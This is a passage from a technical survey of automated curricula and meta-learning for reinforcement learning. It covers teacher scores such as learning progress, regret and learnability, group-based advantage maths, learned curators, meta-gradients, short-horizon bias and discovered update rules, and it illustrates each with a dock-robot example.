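The teacher can't observe the student's competence directly, because competence depends on all of the student's weights. The teacher has only the results of tasks it has already set, and every update to the student makes those results a little out of date. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, therefore treated the problem as a *partially observable* decision process. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) gives the teacher a learned summary of the student's inputs and outputs instead of the weights, and uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to raise the student's relative improvement. Such a teacher may need a lot of experience, since a student's whole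 training run can be a single episode for the teacher.

The reward is also delayed. Suppose the dock robot can't cross a cluttered office until it can steer through narrow gaps. Practising gaps may not improve its success in the office at first, so a teacher that looks only one update ahead would never set gap practice as a task. The single-step rule for choosing computations has the same flaw.

Even an immediate improvement is hard to measure. If an update raises the student's success rate from 50% to 52%, the teacher needs about 5,000 attempts before the update and 5,000 after it for the gain to be twice its standard error. Most teachers therefore use a score that is quicker to compute.

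### Learning progress, regret and learnability

*Learning progress* is the student's recent improvement on a task. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) measured it in several ways, including how much the error on an example fell after the network trained on it. They treated task choice as a *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's payoff. Matiisen and colleagues measured progress by the absolute value of the slope of the student's learning curve, so that a task also gets more practice when the student starts to forget it.

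*Regret* is the gap between the best possible return on a task and the student's return:

$$\mathrm{regret}(x) = V^*(x) - V^\pi(x)$$

An impossible task has zero regret, because even a perfect policy would fail. The best possible return is usually unknown, so teachers approximate regret. PAIRED, a 2020 method by Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, trains a second agent and measures how far it outperforms the student. Prioritized Level Replay (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) needs no second agent, because it replays the levels on which the student's value predictions were furthest off.

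A robot that already has a planner can estimate its fast policy's regret by comparing the policy with the planner. On an unfamiliar layout, the dock robot's planner finds a 10-step route where the fast policy takes 100 steps, so the estimated regret is 90 steps. On a familiar layout, it is zero. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the planner's world model.

*Learnability* is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's success rate on the task. This is the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, and it is highest when the student succeeds half the time. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues proposed selecting tasks by this score in *No Regrets* (2024).

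Five invented practice tasks for the dock robot show that the three scores can disagree. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Practice task | Success rate now | Best possible | Recent gain | Regret | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered layout | 99% | 100% | None | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Partly learned layout | 50% | 100% | 10 points | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Layout far beyond the policy | 1% | 100% | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
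| Sealed room with no route | 0% | 0% | None | 0 | 0 |
| Dock behind one of two identical doors | 50% | 50% | None | 0 | 0.25 |

Choosing by regret would select the layout on which the policy almost always fails. Learnability scores don't distinguish the partly learned layout from the two doors, where the robot can only guess. Choosing by learning progress would select the best task here, but the teacher has to set every task repeatedly to measure where the policy is improving. This measure would also not count how practising the narrow gaps later helps the robot in the office.

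### What eight attempts can teach

The success rate matters directly in *group-based* training, a common way to train language models to reason. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group. Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, give the usual formula for the advantage of attempt $i$, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

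$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \hat p}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}}$$

The reward $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\hat p$ is the share of attempts in the group that succeeded. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.38. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the group average, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

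For a problem with true success rate $p$, the chance that the eight attempts differ is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% at $p=0.5$, 34% at $p=0.05$ and 8% at $p=0.01$. The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 99% of the time is as unproductive as one it solves 1% of the time. At either rate, the model makes about 103 attempts for every informative group, compared with 8 when it succeeds half the time.

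Gu and colleagues also derive the average size of the advantages in a group, $2\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, which peaks when half the attempts succeed. Without the division in the advantage formula, the average would be $2\hat p(1-\hat p)$, twice the group's learnability. Both versions favour problems of medium difficulty, but the first gives relatively more weight to problems the policy rarely solves. At a success rate of 5%, the first is at 44% of its peak and the second is at 19%.

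A teacher that puts the *true* success rate into the first formula will overrate very hard problems. When $p=0.01$, the formula gives 0.20, but the actual average over groups of eight is only about 0.05, because 92% of groups contain no success and contribute zero.

A teacher can also move the success rate towards the middle by making a task easier. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called R³ that starts the model near the end of a worked solution and gradually moves the starting point back. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If it starts from the beginning, it succeeds about 0.1% of the time, and only 0.8% of groups are informative. If it starts from the last step, it succeeds half the time, and 99% of groups are informative.

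Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, change the budget of time or computation instead. Suppose the dock robot must learn to finish within 15 steps, but ten practice runs on an unfamiliar layout take 60, 70, 80, 85, 95, 105, 110, 125, 130 and 140 steps. Every run fails under the final limit. The teacher in their method finds the tightest limit at which a chosen share of the runs would have succeeded, which is 95 steps if the share is one half. The limit tightens as the robot gets faster. Tzannetos and colleagues prove that, for a simple tree-shaped task, this speeds up learning compared with imposing the final limit from the start.

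They also applied the method to a language model's written reasoning. In one example, the answer to an arithmetic question about a discount shrinks from several sentences to a one-line calculation during 400,000 training episodes. The model thus learns to be both correct and quick, as in distillation, although the teacher only searches for a threshold and doesn't reason.

### Teachers that score existing tasks

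In ACTOR-CURATOR, the teacher selects from a much larger set of tasks, using banks of 12,000 to 30,000 problems. At each step, the system draws a random set of candidates. The *curator*, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, scores each candidate, and the system samples the training batch in proportion to the scores. The student, a language model with 3 billion parameters, attempts the problems and updates its weights. The system then estimates how much the student improved on each problem, and the curator learns to raise the scores of problems with large improvements.

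The estimate reuses the $m$ attempts that the student has already made:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y_j|x)}{\pi_t(y_j|x)}\,A(y_j|x)$$

The ratio shows how much more likely attempt $y_j$ on problem $x$ has become, and $A$ is the attempt's reward minus the average reward. Suppose two of eight attempts succeeded, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If the update makes the successful answers 1.2 times as likely and the failed ones about 0.93 times as likely, the formula gives 0.05, which means the estimated success rate has risen from 25% to 30%. This estimate requires no new attempts from the student. The system also divides by the chance of picking the problem, so that problems don't look less useful just because they are rarely chosen.

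This score credits each problem with the student's improvement on *that same problem*. If practice on fractions helps the student with algebra, the improvement counts towards algebra, so the curator has no direct way to discover that fractions helped. Gu and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the curator stays close to the best available problem, with a shortfall after $T$ steps that grows at most as $T^{2/3}V_T^{1/3}$, where $V_T$ is the total step-to-step change in the problems' usefulness. If usefulness changes by a fixed amount at every step, the bound grows as fast as $T$ and is a very weak guarantee.

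The table compares the curator with uniform random sampling and two other teachers, SEC and PCL. SEC chooses among hand-made categories and favours those with large advantages. PCL picks problems with a predicted success rate near 50%. Each score is the method's best in the first 100 training steps, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Uniform | SEC | PCL | Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
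| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME24 (harder competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

The curator beat uniform sampling on four of the five benchmarks, by wide margins on Countdown and ARC-1D. On AIME24, which has 30 questions, it led to 9 correct answers instead of 7, which the paper's abstract reports as a relative gain of 28.6%. PCL, which comes closest to selecting by learnability alone, beat uniform sampling only on Countdown.

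The budgets are nearly matched, because every method gets the same number of training steps and the curator adds only about 9% to the total time. The result is good evidence that a learned choice of problems can beat a random one, but weaker evidence for a teacher that reasons. Although the curator is a language model, it only outputs a score, and curators of different sizes led to similar long-term performance.

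Mishra, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *TransCurriculum*, use a scoring teacher for a four-legged robot. Each task combines a target velocity, a terrain difficulty and physical conditions such as friction, and the system divides these combinations into 4,000 bins. When the robot does well in a bin, neighbouring bins become more likely too. A small network looks up the most similar past tasks and predicts the robot's reward in each candidate bin, and the system adds to that bin's weight $w_i$ accordingly:

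$$w_i \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(w_i + \beta_0 + \beta_1 \max(\hat r_i, 0),\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The network also predicts learning progress, but the rule uses only the predicted reward $\hat r_i$. If $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are positive, a weight never falls, and mastered bins stay at the maximum of 1. The teacher then mostly sets the order in which conditions become available, and practice within the opened region gradually becomes more uniform.

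The robots' speed depended heavily on whether the teacher had access to history. With a target of 7 metres per second in simulation, robots reached 6.3 with the standard teacher and 6.1 with a recurrent one. With a teacher that had no access to history, they reached 0.5 and failed the task in every run. Mishra and colleagues cite a fixed-rule curriculum from an earlier paper that reached 5.5 metres per second. The comparison between papers isn't exact, but it suggests that a poor learned teacher can be much worse than a simple rule.

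Mishra and colleagues also varied what the teacher controlled. When it controlled only velocity, the real robot ran at 3.65 metres per second when commanded to run at 5. When the teacher also controlled terrain and physical conditions, the robot ran at 4.1, although its top speed in simulation fell from 6.3 to 5.8. Variety in training seems to help on real floors. But no robot in the experiments practised on uniformly sampled conditions, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the teacher's choices.

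### Choosing what to do during "sleep"

A teacher can also choose between kinds of training. In *Modelling the Control of Offline Processing with Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2025), Spens, Burgess and Behrens built a controller that runs between periods of activity. In each "sleep" phase, it can train the student on stored memories, update a model that generates new examples, or train the student on generated examples. The controller learns its sequence of actions by reinforcement learning, with the student's performance on waking as the reward.

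In one experiment, the student learned to recognise ten kinds of clothing. When all ten appeared in each waking phase, the controller learned to use stored images. When only two appeared at a time, it learned to use generated images, which kept the student from forgetting the other kinds.

| Method | Accuracy, two kinds at a time | Accuracy, all ten kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 30.7% | 41.1% |
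| Stored images only | 17.1% | 41.1% |
| Generated images only | 30.7% | 35.5% |

The controller never beat the better fixed choice, but it learned which choice that was, which is useful when an engineer doesn't know the right setting in advance. In a maze that changed gradually, a student trained under the controller reached the goal 82% of the time, compared with 16% when it trained only on stored episodes. The controller had learned to update its world model and then practise in simulation. Spens and colleagues didn't compare it with a fixed schedule that does the same thing every night.

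A separate component chose which images to use. It removed some images, measured how the student's accuracy changed, and learned to predict each image's value. With stored images, accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 30.7% for random selection. Random selection that ensured variety reached 37.8%, so more than half of the improvement could come from variety alone. The component also used a small set of labelled test images that random selection didn't need, and estimating the values took a lot of computation.

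Images close to the average for their class were the most valuable at first, and unusual ones became more valuable later. The controller has learned a short routine and this component computes a score, so neither reasons in the sense of planning a lesson.

### Teachers that write new tasks

A teacher that scores tasks from a bank can't do much if the bank contains nothing suitable. A language model can write new tasks instead. In *MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025), GPT-4o-mini creates practice scenarios for 16 sets of traffic lights. It receives a difficulty level and recent performance figures, then describes a traffic situation in words, which a program turns into a simulation. The language model takes no part in controlling the lights after training.

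A fixed rule sets the difficulty. It raises the level by 0.05 after sustained returns at least 5% above a threshold of 165, or when the level hasn't changed for 15 episodes. It lowers the level by 0.10 when the average return is more than 5% below the threshold. The language model decides only what a scenario of that difficulty looks like.

Wu compared three versions, each with four training runs. The first used a tightly constrained prompt and had a mean return of 157.0. The second used a looser prompt and averaged 160.2, but its results varied more between runs. The third kept the constrained prompt and also let the language model adjust the rewards. It averaged 158.9, with the least variation. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Wu estimates that detecting them reliably would take at least 10 to 20 runs per version.

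The returns in this comparison come from training logs, so each version seems to have been scored on scenarios from its own curriculum, and easier scenarios would raise its score. All three versions also use a language model to write the curriculum, so the experiment can't show whether the model's scenarios are better than random traffic or a schedule written by hand. The threshold of 165 is the average return of a competent fixed-timing controller, and only one of the twelve runs exceeded it.

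Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, address mathematics problems that are too hard for a student to learn from directly. According to *GASP* (2026), their method, SOAR, has a teacher write practice questions for the student and rewards the teacher for the student's measured improvement on a set of real, hard problems. The hard problems influence training only through that measurement.

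If the student never solves the hard problems, their learnability is zero and gives no guidance, but this reward can still credit an easier question if training on it makes the hard problems solvable. The signal is noisy, however. Suppose the student attempts 50 hard problems eight times each. At a success rate of 0.1%, it has a 33% chance of at least one success, and at 1% it would average four successes. The test would usually detect a tenfold improvement, but would measure its size poorly. Each measurement also requires some training first.

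*GASP* also trains a coding model on intermediate problems, but it doesn't reward the teacher directly for progress on the hard ones. In both methods, the teacher writes tasks, which a scoring network can't do. Writing tasks gives the teacher more opportunity to reason about what the student is missing, although a teacher can learn from reward to write useful questions without explicitly diagnosing the student's gaps.

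### When the choice makes little difference

The order of practice sometimes hardly matters. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained image classifiers with examples ordered from easy to hard, from hard to easy, and at random. In standard settings, the three orderings did about equally well, and any benefit seemed to come from letting the training set grow over time. Easy-to-hard ordering helped when training time was short or the labels were noisy. The result may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning, because a classifier gets a training signal even from images it mislabels, while a policy gets none from a group of eight attempts that all fail.

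Graves and colleagues had already found uniform sampling a surprisingly strong baseline. They suggested that the tasks on which a network is progressing fastest dominate its updates anyway. Similarly, in group-based training, uninformative groups contribute nothing to the updates, so the main drawback of random selection is wasted computation. How much a teacher could improve on it depends on the mix of difficulties in the problem bank. Suppose 20% of the problems have a success rate of 50%, and the rest have a rate of 1% or 99%. Uniform sampling produces informative groups 26% of the time, and a perfect teacher could produce nearly four times as many. If 80% of the problems had the 50% success rate, a perfect teacher could produce only about 1.2 times as many.

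Approximate scores can also select the wrong tasks. Rutherford and colleagues found that established regret-based methods, unless heavily tuned, often did no better than choosing levels at random. The methods' scores did not identify the levels that the student solved only sometimes, and selecting those levels directly worked better.

Selecting by learnability fails when the outcome is random. On the task with two identical doors, the robot will always succeed half the time, so the learnability score stays at its maximum and the robot keeps practising a task it cannot improve at. Learning progress on this task is zero on average, but two successive groups of eight attempts will differ by about 20 percentage points by chance. A teacher that rewards any change will reward this difference as if it were learning. Difficulty alone is also a poor guide. When Spens and colleagues trained their classifier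 on the hardest stored images, accuracy fell to 14.5%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

A reasoning teacher might do better here. It could examine the task, work out that the camera can't show which door is right, and either drop the task or add a window. A teacher that relies on scores computed from results needs to see many attempts to detect this, if it can detect it at all. None of the experiments above tests whether reasoning gives a teacher this advantage.

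Finally, a teacher can improve the student on practice tasks while making it worse at the tasks that count, and a teacher and student that keep adapting to each other can make training unstable. Suppose the dock robot practises almost entirely on unfamiliar layouts, and its time on them falls from 100 steps to 40. If it forgets a little and its time on familiar layouts rises from 10 steps to 12, the average becomes

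$$0.98 \times 12 + 0.02 \times 40 = 12.56$$

compared with 11.8 before. The robot has improved by 60 steps on the layouts it practised, yet the curriculum has made it worse overall. Familiar layouts are so common that losing about 1.2 steps on each would cancel the entire gain. Gu and colleagues partly guard against such drift by drawing candidates from the whole bank and weighting improvement by how much each problem counts in the final evaluation. The dock robot's teacher could likewise keep familiar layouts in the mix and test the policy on the ordinary 98-to-2 split before accepting an update.

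## Learning how the fast policy should learn

As the dock robot practises the tasks in its curriculum, a separate update rule determines how each experience changes its weights. Engineers usually write that rule by hand and set a few numbers in it, such as the learning rate, which scales each change, and the discount $\gamma$. *Meta-learning* uses optimisation to improve some part of the training process. An *inner loop* trains the policy as usual, then an *outer loop* measures how well the trained policy performs and adjusts that part of the process.

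### What the outer loop passes on

MAML, short for Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, passes on a starting point. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as learning initial weights that can adapt to a new task within a few updates. The update rule stays fixed. With a single update, the weights for task $i$ become

$$\theta_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

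where $L_i$ is the task's loss and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The outer loop changes the shared starting weights $\theta$ to reduce $\sum_i L_i(\theta_i)$, the total loss *after* the update. The starting weights may therefore be bad at every task, provided that one update makes them good at any of them.

RL² trains a network that can adapt without changing its weights. *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) explains the method using Harry Harlow's experiment with monkeys. The monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, for six rounds before a new pair replaced them. After many pairs, a monkey needed only one round to learn which new object to pick. In RL², the outer loop trains a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next, on many related tasks. The weights change too slowly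 to solve any single task, but they capture what the tasks have in common. The network learns each new task quickly by using its internal activity to keep track of what has happened so far. A dock robot trained this way could try one of two identical doors, find a wall behind it, and use the other door from then on.

Meta-gradient methods learn settings of the update rule, such as the discount factor. The most ambitious approach replaces the whole rule with a neural network and learns its weights.

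### Deriving a meta-gradient

Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights, $\tau$ a batch of experience and $\eta$ the settings to tune. The two levels are

$$\theta' = \theta + f(\tau, \theta, \eta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\eta\, J'(\tau', \theta')$$

where $f$ is the update rule and $J'$ measures the updated policy on fresh experience $\tau'$. The settings affect $J'$ only through the new weights, so the chain rule gives

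$$\frac{\partial J'}{\partial \eta} = \frac{\partial J'}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}$$

The outer loop then moves $\eta$ a little in the direction that improves $J'$. Fresh experience is important because an update can look good on the data it was computed from just by fitting the noise.

Suppose the dock robot stores one number, $v$, as its estimate of the return from its starting position. The estimate is −6, although the true return is −10. The robot takes a step, receives a reward of −1 and reaches a position with a stored value of −9. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update is

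$$v' = v + 0.5\,(-1 - 9\gamma - v)$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the new estimate is −7.55. Its derivative with respect to $\gamma$ is $0.5 \times (-9) = -4.5$, so a higher discount would have lowered the estimate further. A second run from the same position then has a return of −10. The squared error is $(-10 - v')^2 \approx 6.0$, and its derivative with respect to $v'$ is $-2(-10 + 7.55) = 4.9$. Multiplying the two gives

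$$\frac{d\,\text{error}}{d\gamma} = 4.9 \times (-4.5) \approx -22$$

The error falls as $\gamma$ rises. With an outer learning rate of 0.001, $\gamma$ rises to 0.922, and the same update would then have produced −7.65, which is closer to the true value.

The calculation is even simpler for the learning rate. If $\theta' = \theta - \alpha g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss, then the derivative of the next loss with respect to $\alpha$ is $-g'g$, where $g'$ is the gradient on the fresh data. The outer loop raises the learning rate when the two successive gradients have the same sign, because the step was too short, and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

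### Tuning one run, or a population of runs

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver applied the method to 57 Atari games, training for 200 million frames on each. They tuned $\gamma$ and a second setting, $\lambda$, which sets how much the update relies on observed rewards rather than stored value estimates. Scores are medians across games, where 100% matches a human player. Test episodes began either from positions in human play or from the game's ordinary start after a random wait. The two values of $\gamma$ in the headings are the fixed discount in the baseline and in the outer objective.

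| Settings tuned | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | Ordinary starts, 0.99 | Ordinary starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| $\lambda$ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| $\gamma$ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| Both | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Tuning $\gamma$ helped in every column without requiring extra game experience. Adjusting the discount by hand also gave much of the benefit. Raising the fixed discount from 0.99 to 0.995 improved the baseline by about 65 points in both kinds of test, and tuning both settings on top of that added 81 points from human starts and 31 from ordinary ones. But tuning $\gamma$ with the meta-gradient from a discount of 0.99 helped more than switching to a fixed discount of 0.995.

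The method still required human choices. The outer objective needs its own discount, and Xu and colleagues chose the outer loop's settings using six of the games. They also had to feed the current $\gamma$ into the policy and the value function, because a value learned for one discount is wrong for another. Without that input, the score from human starts was 183%, below the hand-tuned baseline.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training, which needs no derivatives. As *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes it, several copies of the network train in parallel, each with its own settings. At regular intervals, a copy with a low score replaces its weights and settings with those of a better copy, then randomly alters the settings. Because this happens throughout training, the surviving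 network has followed a *schedule* of settings, and the search takes about as long as one run. It still uses the computation of the whole population, so twenty copies should be compared with the best of twenty ordinary runs with randomly chosen settings. According to the 2021 paper, population-based training tends to beat this kind of random search.

### A learning rule found by search

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) learned an update rule on toy environments and found that agents trained with it could play Atari games reasonably well. A successor, published in *Nature* in 2025 and described on the project's page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), replaced the hand-written loss with a *meta-network*. This network takes an agent's rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions to move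 towards. It starts with random weights, so the learning rule is random at first. A large population of agents trains with it, each in its own environment, and a meta-gradient adjusts it so that the agents earn more reward.

The agents also make predictions whose meaning is not fixed in advance. After the search, some of these predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how uncertain the policy would soon be.

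The search produced two rules. The team discovered Disco57 using 57 Atari games, then tested it on two collections not used in the search, the generated video games of ProcGen and the three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30. For Disco103, they added those collections to the search and tested on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules beat or came close to the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that searching over more environments gave a stronger rule. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) summarise the rules as matching or surpassing human-designed objectives on Atari, ProcGen and Crafter. Only results on environments outside a rule's search show transfer, so for Disco103 the Crafter result is better evidence of it than the Atari result.

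An independent test was less favourable. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) trained small networks with Disco103 for 4 million steps on six tasks and compared them with DQN, a standard algorithm from the previous decade. Disco103 trailed on Acrobot, LunarLander, Breakout and Space Invaders. It led on Qbert, with 874 points to 409, and on Seaquest, with 441 to 389, although the five Seaquest runs varied too much for that lead to be meaningful. The search that produced Disco103 had included all four Atari games, but its agents were much larger, learned from images and trained for at least 20 million steps. The agents in *GREMLIN* received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images. The test suggests that Disco103 is not a safe default for a small fast policy with little training time.

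Luo and Li also tested Disco103 in another unfamiliar setting, where the agent's partner was learning too. In short runs of a navigation task, the pair's return rose by 1.07. When the trained agent was put back with its original, untrained partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before training, so the improvement had come from the partner. A hand-designed algorithm did better than Disco103 in the short runs, but Disco103 did better in runs eight times as long. In a cooking game with unfamiliar partners, agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0, and those trained with the hand-designed algorithm scored 3.0.

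The search needs far more computing power than most robotics groups have, but they can use the published rule without repeating it. Gaspard reports that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, and that Disco57 reached its best version after about 34 billion steps of game experience. Gaspard also tried a smaller search, with 16 randomly generated environments and about 616 hours of graphics-processor time. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games tested but scored below DQN on all six human-designed ones.

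### Lowering trust in updates

A monitor can also regulate learning more directly, by shrinking updates when something seems wrong with them. In *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the variance of recent *temporal-difference errors* as a warning signal. Each error is the gap between a value estimate and the reward plus the next estimate. When the variance is below its running average, a trust score between 0 and 1 rises by 0.02. Otherwise, the score falls by 0.05. The trust score then scales the learning rate.

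They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and corrupted half of the rewards by adding a random number between −10 and 10.

| Method | Mean final return | Runs that failed late |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | −6.3 | 4 of 5 |
| Fixed schedule that lowers the learning rate | 13.4 | 2 of 5 |
| Learning rate adapted to gradient statistics | 29.5 | 2 of 5 |
| Trust that can only fall | −43.9 | 3 of 5 |
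| Trust that can recover | 61.6 | 1 of 5 |

The evidence is weak. The paper presents the last column as a 50% reduction in failures against the best alternative, but the difference is one run. The 32-point gap in mean return is smaller than its standard error of about 53. In a second comparison under the same kind of noise, an agent without the trust score did better than an agent with it, 127.4 to 88.5. When the share of corrupted rewards grew from 20% to 60% during training, the trust score helped slightly, with 21.4 against 18.6 and again one fewer failure. Agents that train for longer on HalfCheetah typically earn returns in the thousands, so all of these agents had barely begun to learn.

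The explanation for the recovery rule also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues found that equal steps of 0.03 up and down did worse, which they attribute to trust getting stuck near zero. But for any given sequence of errors, a trust score that rises by 0.02 and falls by 0.05 can never be higher than one that moves by 0.03 both ways. With the unequal steps, trust drifts downwards unless the variance is below its average more than 71% of the time. If the unequal steps help, they must do so by changing the errors that follow.

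A more basic problem is that the variance measures how erratic the errors are, which has no direct link to whether the rewards are right. If a faulty sensor adds the same bonus every time the dock robot bumps a wall, the value estimates adjust, the errors settle and trust recovers while the robot learns to bump walls. Conversely, if the robot expects 10 steps in an unfamiliar layout but needs 100, its errors become erratic and the learning rate drops in the episodes the robot most needs to learn from.

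### Short-horizon bias

The derivation above measured $\gamma$ by its effect on a single update, as Xu and colleagues did on Atari. Their outer objective has a discount of 0.99 or higher, so it counts rewards far ahead *within an episode*, but it covers the effect of only one update *in training*. According to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), most methods that tune settings during a single run also consider only one update ahead. This favors settings that bring quick gains.

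*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) explains why this drives the learning rate too low. Suppose a policy has two weights, $x$ and $y$, with loss $\tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12 (0.01)\,y^2$. The gradient for $x$ is large and has noise of variance 1, while the gradient for $y$ is small and exact. At a learning rate of 1, each update replaces $x$ with pure noise and moves $y$ only 1% closer to 0, its best value. Training starts with $y = 10$ and an average $x^2$ of 1, so the expected loss is 1.

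| Learning rate | Expected loss after 1 update | Expected loss after 200 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 1 for 180 updates, then 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

After one update, the low rate scores much better because it immediately reduces the noise in $x$. By the end, however, $y$ is still most of its starting distance from where it should be. Wu and colleagues trace the bias to the combination of noise and unequal steepness. They prove that with only one weight, choosing the best rate for the next update is also best in the long run, at least for simple losses like this one. For losses without noise, they cite an earlier result by Martens and Grosse that looking one update ahead is enough if the outer loop also chooses the momentum, the share of each update that carries over into the next.

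In their own version with 1,000 weights and 250 updates, a schedule optimised for the final loss reached a loss of 4.25. Choosing the best settings one update ahead gave 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from fixed settings. They then trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. After 20,000 updates, a schedule tuned to do well after 100 updates had a training loss more than a thousand times higher than one tuned for all 20,000, though the gap in classification errors was smaller.

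These tests concern learning rates in supervised learning, so they don't contradict the Atari gains, which came from tuning the discount. Similar losses seem likely wherever a setting's benefits come late. Exploration, for example, usually lowers the return until the policy finds something useful. Population-based training has the same problem. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* points out that good hand-made schedules keep the learning rate high for much of training, whereas population members copy whichever member is currently ahead.

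### Why not look further ahead

Looking further ahead means following the effect of a setting through many updates. For a single weight, the derivative grows by the recursion

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\eta} = \Big(1 + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_t}\Big)\frac{d\theta_t}{d\eta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \eta}$$

The usual way to compute this works backwards from the end of training and has to store the weights at every update. A policy with 80 million weights, the size of the first Helix's fast network, takes up 320 megabytes at 4 bytes per weight, so a thousand updates would take 320 gigabytes. Working forwards avoids this storage but needs an extra copy of the weights for each setting being learned. That is feasible for a single learning rate but not for a meta-network, which has too many settings.

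Long horizons also make the meta-gradient noisier. If the factor in brackets is 1.05 at each of 100 updates, the recursion multiplies an early effect by 131. If it is 0.95, less than 1% of the effect remains. A small random difference between runs can therefore change the meta-gradient a lot. Each outer step also takes longer because it requires a longer stretch of training.

Each proposed remedy deals with part of this. Xu and colleagues' equations include a fading record of how earlier settings affected the weights. This takes little compute but leaves out the factor in brackets, and they switched it off in their Atari runs. Some later methods look several updates ahead and do better, according to the 2021 paper on gradient bias. Oh and colleagues reduced the memory problem by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the others. Wu and colleagues suggest removing the causes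 of the bias, either with larger batches, which have less noise, or with update rules that even out the steep and shallow directions, but they did not show that this works in practice. When they removed the noise artificially, by using one batch for the whole lookahead, the outer loop set learning rates so high that training became unstable.

### Optimisation without deliberation

Laird and Mohan reserved their Level 3 for *deliberate* changes to an agent's learning mechanisms. The methods in this section change those mechanisms without deliberation. MAML, RL² and the discovered rules acquire their abilities from optimisation over many training runs. Before a new task begins, that optimisation has already set MAML's initial weights, the weights of RL²'s recurrent network and the weights of the discovered rules' meta-network. Xu and colleagues' method responds to the run in progress by following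 a derivative, and population-based training does so by copying the current best performer. Neither method diagnoses why learning has stalled or improves its own outer loop.

The dock robot's faulty sensor rewards it for bumping walls, so every outer loop that measures success by recorded reward would count the resulting policy as an improvement. A meta-gradient would tune the discount to help the robot collect more of the false reward. To find the fault, a reasoning layer has to consider a cause that nobody listed among the settings. It could compare the sensor's readings with the camera's, conclude that the sensor is broken, and discard those rewards while the robot keeps learning from the rest at the normal rate.

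A reasoning layer that diagnoses a single run may also get the cause wrong, because it has evidence only from that run. A discovered rule has at least worked on thousands of agents, and applying it takes little computation. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that researchers had hardly compared even existing meta-learning methods with one another. Their comparison includes language models that propose learning rules, a step towards agents that edit training code.

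## Reasoning agents that write rewards and training code

An agent that can edit training code can read the log of a disappointing run, hypothesize what went wrong, and change the reward, data or algorithm before the next run, including in ways that no one listed beforehand. Human engineers work similarly, so the natural comparison is with the training recipes they write.

### Eureka

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues' language model set a controller's objective at run time, which left no lasting change. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write the reward that a policy *trains* on. Their system looks for reward code $R$ that achieves

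$$\max_R\ F\big(\mathcal{A}(R)\big)$$

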